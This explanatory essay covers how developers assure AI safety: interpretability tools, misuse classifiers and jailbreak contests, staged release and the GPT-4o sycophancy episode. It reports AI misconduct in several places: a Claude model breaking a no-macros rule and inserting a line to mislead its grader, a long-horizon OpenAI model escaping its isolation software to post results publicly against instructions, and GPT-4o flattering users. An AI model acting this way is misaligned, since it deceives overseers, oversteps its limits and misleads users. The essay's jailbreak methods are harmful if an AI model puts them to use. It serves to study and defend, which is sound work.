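The newest of these tools produces ordinary prose. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy receives a single activation and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both for a close match, on the theory that a description from which the activation can be rebuilt must contain much of what was in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as

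share explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation)/(average squared distance from the mean activation)

Always guessing the mean would score 0, and perfect prediction would score 1. The system scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions leave between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation unexplained.

Nothing in this training requires the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In early attempts, some systems degenerated into garbled text while their scores kept improving. The researchers solved this by first training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. To check whether the descriptions were connected to the model's behaviour, they used a small puzzle. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its system instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers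 edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often, so the description had captured something that influenced the choice, at least in this setting. The effect was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the puzzle through the service Anthropic sells to the public.

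Researchers have already used the method to trace a fault before a model's release. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Korean or Arabic. The descriptions mentioned the language long before the model wrote in it, as though the user must really be a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found foreign-language conversations in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. A test could have shown how often the fault occurred, but it would not have pointed to the cause.

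The descriptions were more troubling in the review of another model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told to complete a training task without macros, which are stored sequences of commands. It used one anyway and added a line to its program saying it had not. The model did not explain this in its written output, but the descriptions referred to a grader and to the line as a way to mislead that grader.

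### How often the descriptions mention a test

The measurements most relevant to safety assurance are those of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this awareness in 16% of runs of a test in which Claude could delete files or do other damage while writing code, although the model never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations on Claude's website.

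These percentages are useful for comparing one test with another, but they don't measure how often the model recognised a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 tokens at random from each run and counted the run as aware if even one of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. A grader that wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 would therefore flag about 5% of runs. The method flagged two of 50 records of Anthropic's staff using its coding agent, and both were conversations about designing tests. The method can also miss runs in which the model suspects a test. In a scenario where Claude has the chance to blackmail an engineer, its answers openly mentioned such a suspicion more often than the descriptions did, probably because 50 tokens are a small part of a long answer.

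The comparisons have better support. Descriptions mentioned tests more often when the researchers steered the model towards awareness, and less often when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to sound more natural, mentions became rarer or stayed the same in all 11, although some differences were too small to mean much. A developer who wants to argue that test results will hold in deployment can use these comparisons to find the least convincing tests and check whether a rewrite has improved them.

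The descriptions also include made-up details. One about a rhyming couplet quoted a line about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Statements about the general theme are more reliable than names and quotations, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Readers can check a quotation against the original text, but they have no original to check when a description states that the model intended to mislead a grader, which is the kind of statement investigators care about most. The tool that writes the descriptions is itself a language model, as hard to read as the one it describes, and it may add inferences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat its output as a source of hypotheses to confirm by other means, as they did with the graph for 491 and the mistranslated training data.

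The other obstacle is the amount of text the method must generate, which is roughly 500 times the length of the answer when every token is described. The researchers find it impractical for records longer than about 10,000 tokens. It can help people investigate a few hundred suspicious conversations, but not monitor a billion a day.

Probes still take little compute at that scale, and so do some newer tools. One of them, the Jacobian lens, reads concepts from an intermediate layer of a model with a single multiplication by a fixed table of numbers. Researchers compute the table by averaging, over many positions in many texts, how small changes at that layer would affect what comes later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report a preliminary finding in *Circuits Updates* that some kinds of position contribute mostly noise and that discarding them makes the readings more reliable. The lens is another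 tool whose accuracy depends on the text used to build it.

### Most problems, or a guarantee

Amodei makes the most ambitious case for this research. He argues that tests of behaviour may be informative but cannot settle whether a model is deceptive, because a deceptive model would try to pass them. Developers can also discover jailbreaks only by trial and error, one at a time. If they could see how jailbreaks work inside the model, they might be able to block them systematically. Better understanding would also let developers set bounds on a model's possible errors, so he thinks it could allow models to be used in more financial and safety-critical settings. He compares the goal to an MRI scan that would probably find a wide range of faults, including ones nobody had thought to test for.

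If such a scan worked, a developer could learn about the model once instead of learning about each setting where it is used. Amodei gave Anthropic a target date of 2027 for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems". He thought a sophisticated and reliable scan was very likely within five to ten years, but worried that powerful AI might come first.

By December 2026 the results were some way short of the target. Anthropic reports that auditors without access to Haiku's training data uncovered its hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders, and less than 3% of the time without them, even with other interpretability methods. This is an advance, because the earlier success had depended on the training data. But the auditors still failed in at least 85% of attempts, on a model deliberately given one large problem with dozens of visible symptoms.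 The experiment tested only one planted motive, so the percentage may not apply to other faults. Nearly all the evidence on these autoencoders comes from Anthropic, which invented them and tested them on its own models, although it has released code and versions for open models that outsiders can examine.

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but he changed his mind. He agrees with its supporters that behavioural tests are weak, but argues that interpretability doesn't meet the standard they set for those tests either. Superposition makes models hard to read, and the best tools introduce errors of their own. Above all, safety requires proving a negative. Researchers can find a mechanism for deception, but if they don't, they may have missed it, and nobody can say how much of a model they would have to understand to be confident that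 it has none.

One reader answered that a developer who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, so anything hidden in the rest would do no harm. Nanda disagreed, at least given what researchers currently count as understanding, because a reconstruction made of named features can carry extra information in the exact values of its numbers, and a feature may not mean quite what its name suggests. He thought a stricter definition might fix this, but a very long list of small habits might still combine in ways nobody foresaw, even if each made sense on its own. His greatest doubt was whether anyone could get near 99.9%. He also hedged his forecast because he did not feel able to predict what large numbers of AI systems doing interpretability research might achieve.

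He still recommends looking inside the model as well as using other methods, because it may catch faults that they miss. This helps only if the methods miss different faults, as with separately written versions of a program. For example, a behavioural test with no Igala questions will miss a fault that appears only in Igala, and so will a probe built without Igala examples.

Nanda's team has since reorganised its work around this view. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which he published with Lewis Smith and six colleagues in December 2025, describes a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that are directly relevant to safety and have measurable results. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he named Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the examples that had influenced him.

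A year later Anthropic's team announced a similar change. Its main aim had been to understand models fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey writes that it now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not supposed to take, and investigators need to know why a model acted as it did. They have relied on models' written reasoning, but this is becoming weaker evidence because newer models can do more of their problem-solving without writing it down. The team also wants to catch this kind of misbehaviour as it happens and to predict what a new round of training will do.

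This is a strong argument about priorities, and it is compatible with Amodei's longer-term hopes. A team that has to explain last month's incident can't wait for a complete theory. But a complete theory would let a developer rely on English results when the model is used in Igala. Two of the best-known teams in the field now put less effort into developing such a theory, so for some years developers will probably have to keep sampling each new setting, with better tools for deciding where to sample and explaining what they find.

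In a safety case, today's tools can therefore support particular steps of the argument by providing evidence that, for example, a model did not treat a test as a test, or that two odd behaviours have the same cause. A hospital that rents a model can't produce such evidence itself, and one with its own fine-tuned copy would have to check whether the developer's tools still work on it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw their autoencoders transfer well between differently trained versions of a model but did not study this carefully. Nanda expects tools to break only if the later training is a sizeable fraction of the original training, and thinks developers could afford to refit them regularly.

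### The comparison with medicines

Some people think we may not need to understand how an AI model works if it does well in large, honest tests, because we already accept medicines on that basis. Paracetamol has been on sale for decades, and pharmacologists still disagree about exactly how it relieves pain. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century with only a vague idea of how they worked. Regulators approve a drug because trials show that it helps more than it harms, and few patients would refuse a good medicine because nobody could explain it.

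The comparison holds for a narrow product. A hospital that keeps its triage aid unchanged, gives it one task and tests it on its own patients is running something quite like a drug trial, and can reach a sound conclusion without examining the model's activations.

The comparison with a drug trial fails for a general assistant, because a trial tests a stable product in a defined use. Every tablet contains the same amount of the same compound, the protocol sets the dose, and the trial doctors record who took the drug and for what. A manufacturer that changes the formula or wants to sell the drug for another disease has to supply more evidence. But a developer may update an assistant several times a year, and users put it to new purposes every day without asking anyone.

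In practice, doctors prescribe many drugs for conditions the trials did not cover, and elderly patients take combinations that nobody has tested together. But when doctors go beyond the trials, they often rely on what they know about how drugs affect the body. For example, it is uncertain how paracetamol relieves pain, but toxicologists know a good deal about how an overdose damages the liver. The body turns a small part of each dose into a poisonous by-product, which a substance called glutathione neutralises. An overdose uses up the glutathione. This explains why malnourished people can be at risk from lower doses, and why doctors treat an overdose with acetylcysteine, which helps the body make more glutathione.

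A doctor can apply that knowledge to a patient unlike anyone in a trial, without fully understanding how the drug works. The equivalent for AI developers would be an account of how a model comes to recommend an overdose, detailed enough to predict which questions, in any language, will lead to that recommendation. Such an account would cover much less than Amodei's scan, and the explanation of 491 suggests that it may be possible for some faults. But so far, researchers have usually had to see a fault before they could explain it.

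## Guarding against misuse that no one has listed

Even a developer who fully understood how the assistant works out a dose would not know why a user wants that information. A pharmacist, a novelist, a mother whose toddler has swallowed some tablets and a man who plans to poison his brother may all ask how much paracetamol is dangerous, and the same accurate answer serves all four. The developer can write a rule against helping poisoners, but the model can't apply it when nothing in the message suggests that the user is one.

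Misuse can be harder to judge in biology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a request for help with a grant application for experiments that would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more dangerous. Such work can lead to vaccines or to weapons, and Anthropic was suspicious partly because the applicants planned to do it at a military institute. Sometimes even the researchers don't know the purpose of their work. The Soviet Biopreparat programme employed thousands of scientists to develop biological weapons, and most believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

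The harm can also lie outside the conversation, as it does with phishing emails. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found that its model Claude was running over 4,700 invented personas on these apps and talking to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of a normal companion app, and no single exchange revealed that customers were paying to talk to people who did not exist.

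A harmful project may also consist entirely of harmless tasks. A buyer in Moscow used Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, all of which looked like routine office work. Anthropic concluded from the whole record that he was getting round European trade controls, probably for Russian government and defence customers.

A developer can add each kind of misuse to its list of forbidden uses after discovering it, but a list compiled this way always lags behind the people it is meant to stop. Anthropic, for example, treats conventional weapons development as a category that is new since its previous report, in November 2025, and has recently launched classifiers for it.

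### People who search for the failure

Tests based on ordinary traffic estimate how often users will stumble on a failure, but an adversary goes looking for one. Suppose each attempt to get a forbidden answer has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A developer could truthfully report that its safeguards stop 99.9% of attempts even if most people who tried 1,000 times would get through. A thousand messages would be a millionth of the imagined assistant's daily traffic.

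Real attempts are not independent. If a safeguard always blocks a particular request, sending it 1,000 times achieves nothing. But someone who changes the wording after each refusal learns from the refusals, and may need far fewer attempts than the formula suggests. Once a wording works, he can keep using it, so his success rate may jump from 0.1% to nearly 100%. He can also post it online. If 5,000 people each send it ten times in a day, the assistant could give as many as 50,000 harmful answers that nobody would have predicted from a sample of last month's messages.

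In developers' own tests of models released up to July 2025, the success rate of prompt injection had been falling slightly, but attackers who had ten attempts still succeeded about half the time (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, update to the *International AI Safety Report*). If those attempts were independent, each had about a 6.7% chance of success, and an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 99.9% of the time.

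### What each layer misses

Because every safeguard has gaps, developers use several at once, a strategy they call defence in depth.

Developers can begin by removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that this seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. But the datasets are too large for anyone to be sure that nothing dangerous remains. Some knowledge is also too valuable to remove, since a programmer who repairs security holes needs much the same skills as a criminal who exploits them.

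Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves in place the knowledge needed to answer them. It misses requests that don't resemble the ones in training, including many in low-resource languages, and attackers keep finding new requests that get through.

Classifiers check the model's work from outside, and developers can update them without retraining the model. But a classifier that reads one conversation at a time will miss a project spread over 50 of them, and it has no information about the customers of a dating app.

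Account checks can connect those conversations by showing who is asking and what else that person has asked. But people can open new accounts. After Anthropic banned the operators of the platform behind the chikungunya application, they returned within days. Investigators also need stored conversations, and some services keep none.

Finally, a developer can restrict its models' most dangerous capabilities to people it has vetted. Anthropic now considers this the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological capabilities. Andrew Weber, a former American assistant secretary of defence, also called for it in a *New York Times* report by Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Vetting establishes who people are, which is only a rough guide to what they will do. Most Biopreparat scientists could have passed by answering honestly, and a gifted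 student at an unknown university might fail.

### A million false alarms a day

Rare misuse is hard to police even with an accurate classifier. Suppose one in a million of the imagined assistant's messages is malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of the malicious messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Messages a day | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
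| Harmless | 999,999,000 | about 1,000,000 | about 999,000,000 |

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is true. If each reviewer checked one alarm a minute for eight hours a day, the developer would need nearly 2,100 reviewers to check them all. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to about one in a million.

How much these errors matter depends on what the developer does with an alarm. Refusing one harmless message in 1,000 is a nuisance many users would put up with. Closing the account or calling the police would harm about 1,000 innocent people for every guilty one, so the developer should usually respond to an alarm by looking more closely.

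Suppose the developer runs a second classifier, just as accurate, on the flagged messages. If its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, about 900 true alarms and 1,000 false ones remain, which a small team could review in a morning. In practice the mistakes will be related. If one classifier wrongly flags a toxicologist's question, the other probably will too.

Counting alarms by account helps for a similar reason. If 50 million people each send 20 messages in a day, only about 56 of them will set off three random false alarms, whereas someone who sends 20 malicious messages will set off about 19 alarms. The toxicologist is again the exception, because her false alarms aren't random. An attacker who spreads his messages over many accounts will also be harder to spot.

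### When the layers miss the same messages

Suppose the developer has three layers of defence, each of which misses 10% of malicious messages. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. If all three miss the same messages, the share is 10%, and the second and third layers add nothing. Of the 1,000 malicious messages a day, either one or 100 would get through, and the 10% figures alone can't tell the developer which. The overlap may be worse than it was for separately written programs, because attackers discard every wording that any layer stops and share the ones that get past all of them.

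Anthropic's tests of its own safeguards give some idea of how often different layers miss the same attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested different combinations of layers on a sample of the prompts that people had written to attack a protected version of Claude. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of them, probably because the attackers had changed the meaning of many questions while trying to get them through. Refusal training reduced the figure only to 14%. Adding a classifier that reads the user's message reduced it to 2%, and adding a second that reads the answer reduced it to 0.5%. The second classifier therefore stopped three-quarters of the attacks that the first had missed, which means the two differed enough in what they missed to be useful together.

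*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares pairs of detectors. Two classifiers made from language models tended to rate the same attacks as suspicious, so using both was only modestly better than using one. The ratings from a probe of the model's activations matched theirs less often. Combining the probe with one of the classifiers stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. A developer adding one more detector should probably choose a different kind from those already in use.

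### Testing the constitutional classifiers

The "constitution" in the name is a list of rules, in ordinary language, for what is allowed and what is forbidden. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes many examples of both kinds, and developers train two classifiers on them. One classifier reads the user's message, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. To cover a new kind of misuse, developers can edit the rules and generate new examples. This shortens the delay between discovering a misuse and blocking it, although someone still has to discover it.

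Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None got all ten answered, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result is weak evidence of how well a product that people would want to use would resist jailbreaks.

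They then built a more practical version, whose classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Answering took 23.7% more computation. The refusal rate for ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, which could be due to chance. If the increase is real and applies equally to single messages, the imagined assistant would refuse 3.8 million more requests a day. Chemistry questions were affected more than others, so chemists and their students would bear most of the inconvenience.

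People did better than the machine-generated attacks had suggested they would. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to break the system, and its web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the results. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got the system to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The contest was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when normally it could have repaired them.

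The newer system, from January 2026, runs a probe on every conversation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, which evaluates the question and answer together. Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with an updated version of the old design and two intermediate ones. They counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

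| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system needs much less computing than earlier versions. Anthropic estimates that it adds only about 1% to the computing needed to run a large model, so the extra computing is no longer a strong reason to leave a model unprotected.

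The evidence that the final system is also the hardest to break is weaker. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, but they would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none even if the system were as easy to break as the old design. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs together, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. Even this comparison is rough, because the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

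Anthropic's claim of an 87% drop in refusals calls for similar caution, because it compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% rate from 2025. The drop is about a third when the new system is compared with the updated copy of the old design, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%.

No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in more than 1,700 hours. However, experts outside the reward programme did find some for the version with two classifiers in sequence, after considerable effort and with automated tools. In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues reported what they believe is the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against constitutional classifiers, in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*. The attack is hard to stop by judging one conversation at a time, but it is flagged many times while it searches for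 a jailbreak, so they recommend that developers also look for patterns across many messages.

### What developers caught in 2026

Anthropic's September report covers eight months and seven areas of misuse, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and weapons. One group, in Yemen, used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets. The safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation software that runs without Claude.

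In the biology cases, the classifiers blocked the requests connected with the chikungunya application. They also limited a researcher who was planning experiments on bird flu to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave him mostly clerical help. But two projects on venoms and toxins went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices from making known biological weapons, and the people running these projects were trained scientists working on new compounds that might become either painkillers or poisons.

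Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone intended the chikungunya research for a weapon. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions that worried it most, those of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

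Political propaganda is even harder to recognise from its content. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June, describes how accounts that were probably from China used ChatGPT to write comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. An American worried about her own bill might ask ChatGPT for the same comment. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, describes a fake think tank that appeared to have reached few people.

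Some of the harm never passes through the model. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. Local employees who did not know who they were working for seem to have produced much of what it published. Even a perfect filter on ChatGPT would not have stopped that part of the operation.

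These reports cover misuse that the companies noticed and chose to describe, so nobody can calculate from them how common misuse is or what share the safeguards stop. Bengio and colleagues likewise find that AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail are well documented but systematic data on their prevalence are scarce. The example's rate of one malicious message in a million is invented, and it may be much too low for some kinds of misuse. The dating apps alone got about 2.36 million messages from Claude in two weeks, or 169,000 a day, compared with 1,000 malicious messages a day in the example. At that rate of misuse, a classifier with the same accuracy would be right about one time in seven. But to reach that accuracy, it would have to tell fraudulent companions from honest ones, and nothing in the text distinguished them.

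### Why filters cannot catch everything

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers filters that read each prompt and decide whether to let it reach the model. It proves that, for some models, there are harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from innocent ones.

The proof assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model, which is realistic because developers use small classifiers to save money. The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are a form of encryption that is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to open. Most importantly, the result applies to models that the researchers construct for the proof, and they acknowledge that these models' behavior is contrived. The theorem therefore rules out a filter that is guaranteed to work for every model, but it doesn't show that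 the filters on Claude or ChatGPT must fail, or how often they will.

This theorem would not apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but the developer would then have to establish that the filter was safe, which is the original problem. Ball and colleagues also prove versions of the theorem for slower filters, but these assume that the model cooperates with the attacker.

They prove that a filter that reads the model's answers can fail even when it has more computing time than the model, if the harm is hard to judge. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering a company away from certain kinds of customer. The proof needs the harm to be hard to judge because a filter would be simple to build if anyone could easily recognise a harmful answer. That assumption fits subtle bad advice better than a recipe for a known poison.

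All these results concern filters without access to the model's internals. Anthropic's newer system begins with a probe that does have access, so the theorems don't directly apply to it. That leaves open how much the probe misses.

A simpler limit does not depend on cryptography. If a vaccine researcher and a weapons developer send the same words, a filter that checks only those words must either allow both requests or block both, however intelligent it is. Anthropic drew much the same conclusion from the toxin projects. To tell the two people apart, an AI developer needs information from outside the message, such as their history, their employer or what they do next.

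### Raising the cost of harm

Defenders of filters can accept all this and reply that safeguards don't have to be perfect. A front-door lock won't stop every burglar, but it makes burglary slower and riskier, and many people who might try an unlocked door won't break a window.

Safeguards do impose costs. Cunningham and colleagues found that getting round them can make the model less useful. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but 49% under one method of attack and 32% under another. Sharma and colleagues also point out that a complex weapon takes many steps, and an amateur needs good answers at most of them. From their most successful attacker they estimated a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If a project has ten steps, each needs a detailed answer, and the steps are independent, then

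0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

Two independent attempts at each step would raise this to about 17%. But an amateur may not be able to use the second attempt, because he can't tell that the first answer was wrong. Universal jailbreaks remove most of this protection by making all the steps easy at once, which is why Anthropic concentrates on preventing them.

Raising the cost of misuse works best against people who want money and need volume to make it. A scammer who earns two pence a message will give up if safeguards raise his costs to three. He may also switch to another model. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model, found that the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to models it thought less well protected. The safeguards protected Fable, but everyone else benefited less because Zhipu could still try other models. By late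 2025, open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so safeguards on a closed model may only delay access to a dangerous ability.

The argument is weaker for harms that take a single step. A teenager who wants a fake nude picture of a classmate needs one image, not a series of ten answers that a single refusal could interrupt. Safeguards can still deter a casual user, but someone is harmed each time they fail.

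It is weakest for catastrophic harms, where the attacker may be patient and well funded. The one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final system took 30 hours to find, less than a working week. Anthropic paid the four winners of its public contest $55,000 in total, a tiny sum for a government weapons programme. Such a programme would still have to get the materials and do the laboratory work, but those obstacles aren't evidence that a developer's filter works.

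Only the first attacker has to search for a fault. If he publishes what he found, many other people can use it until the developer notices and repairs the fault.

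## Releasing in stages, monitoring and correcting

A fault can keep harming people until the developer learns of it and repairs it. To limit the damage, developers often release a new version in stages. A company may start with its own staff, then give the version to volunteers or a small random share of users, and open it to everyone if nothing serious goes wrong. The company keeps monitoring how people use the system, collecting reports of failures and repairing the faults it finds.

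Suppose the developer of the imagined assistant gives a new version 1% of its traffic, or 10 million messages a day. If the version fails on one message in a million, it fails ten times a day. Most people don't report a bad answer, so suppose one failure in 100 leads to a report. The developer then waits ten days on average for the first report. There is about a 50% chance that no report will arrive in the first week, and a 5% chance that none will arrive in 30 days.

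| | Release to 1% of traffic | Release to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Failures a day | 10 | 1,000 |
| Average wait for the first report | 10 days | 2.4 hours |
| Average number of failures by then | 100 | 100 |
| Further failures if the repair takes five days | 50 | 5,000 |

Only one failure in 100 leads to a report, so about 100 failures happen before the first report, whether or not the release is limited. The limited release protects the people who would otherwise have encountered the fault while the developer was working on it, but not those first 100 people.

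Such a trial could not practically detect a failure rate of one in a billion. At 1% of traffic, the assistant would fail once every 100 days, and the first report would arrive after 10,000 days on average, or about 27 years. After a release to everyone, it would fail once a day, and the first report would arrive after about 100 days.

These waits also depend on what people notice. Users will often complain about an insult, but a parent who trusts a wrong dose has no reason to complain. A release to 1% of traffic brings 10,000 questions a day about painkillers. If the assistant made errors at the highest rate the safety claim allows, it would recommend one overdose every ten days, and the developer would wait nearly three years for a report. But in a month, the same traffic would supply the 300,000 answers needed to support the claim, if somebody graded them. A limited release is therefore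 more useful for collecting real answers to check than for waiting for complaints. It also shows how people react to the new version, which a replay of old conversations can't do.

### Learning from use

OpenAI's policy is iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, learning from how people use it, and improving the safeguards before releasing the next one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because AI is improving gradually, so developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

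There are good reasons to release an AI system in stages and correct it as problems appear. Testers cannot anticipate everything a billion people will ask about, from their illnesses to their half-finished spreadsheets, or every dialect they will use. Bengio and colleagues also find that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use. Repairs are also unusually quick. A carmaker that discovers a faulty brake has to persuade every owner to visit a garage, and some never do. An assistant runs on its developer's computers, so one repair can reach every user within hours.

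OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work on a problem by itself for very long periods, which OpenAI at first released only to some of its own staff. In one task, the model had instructions to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but it followed the different instructions of the public contest it was working on. Earlier models had given up when the software meant to isolate them stopped them, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in that software and then posted its results on a public website.

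OpenAI paused access after this and other incidents, which its existing tests had not predicted. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks. That is a short record, and OpenAI already knew about the replayed tasks, but discovering the problem through a full public release would have been much worse.

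Even this limited release had effects that OpenAI could not reverse. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but other contestants had already seen the model's method and used it in their own entries. The leak was harmless because the method was only a better way to train a small language model, but withdrawing the post would have been just as ineffective if it had contained somebody's medical records.

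Learning from use means that somebody has to experience a failure before the developer can learn from it. This is acceptable when a model gets a film's date wrong, and perhaps when it writes a clumsy email. But if a failure could kill thousands of people, the developer may need to prevent even the first one. OpenAI accepts that some future models may carry unacceptable risks, and suggests testing those models in secure settings or restricting them to trusted users.

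Critics think the policy allows too much before that point. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who called it "reckless experimenting on the public". Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each differs only slightly from the last, and he doubted that OpenAI's would always be so similar. The long-running model is evidence for his concern, since its persistence made failures possible that earlier models had not shown.

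OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, its 2019 language model, because it feared misuse, and later described this as outsized caution. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected that the company had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which was iterative deployment done well. He worried that OpenAI now expected people to produce overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would delay a release. Staged release can put the burden of proof on either side, because a developer can require evidence of safety before each wider stage or keep going until something goes wrong.

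### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to it within a year. The last update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. They included fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user, and an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, so the new reward probably added to the sycophancy.

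The update did well in most of OpenAI's standard tests. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no test required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good results and decided to release the update.

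The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, the company changed the system instructions to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because a hasty switch could have caused new problems.

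Supporters of iterative deployment can point out that real use exposed within days what the tests had missed, and that one repair reached everyone. The speed mattered because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. But the expert testers had sensed that something was off before the release, so OpenAI could have found the problem without hundreds of millions of users if it had taken the testers more seriously.

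A larger A/B test would probably not have helped either. The test measured whether people liked the answers, and the update had trained the model to give answers that people like. Someone whose chatbot has just endorsed their plan to stop taking medication may well give the answer a thumbs-up. A trial can find only the failures that its measurements would reveal, whether it includes 1% of users or many more.

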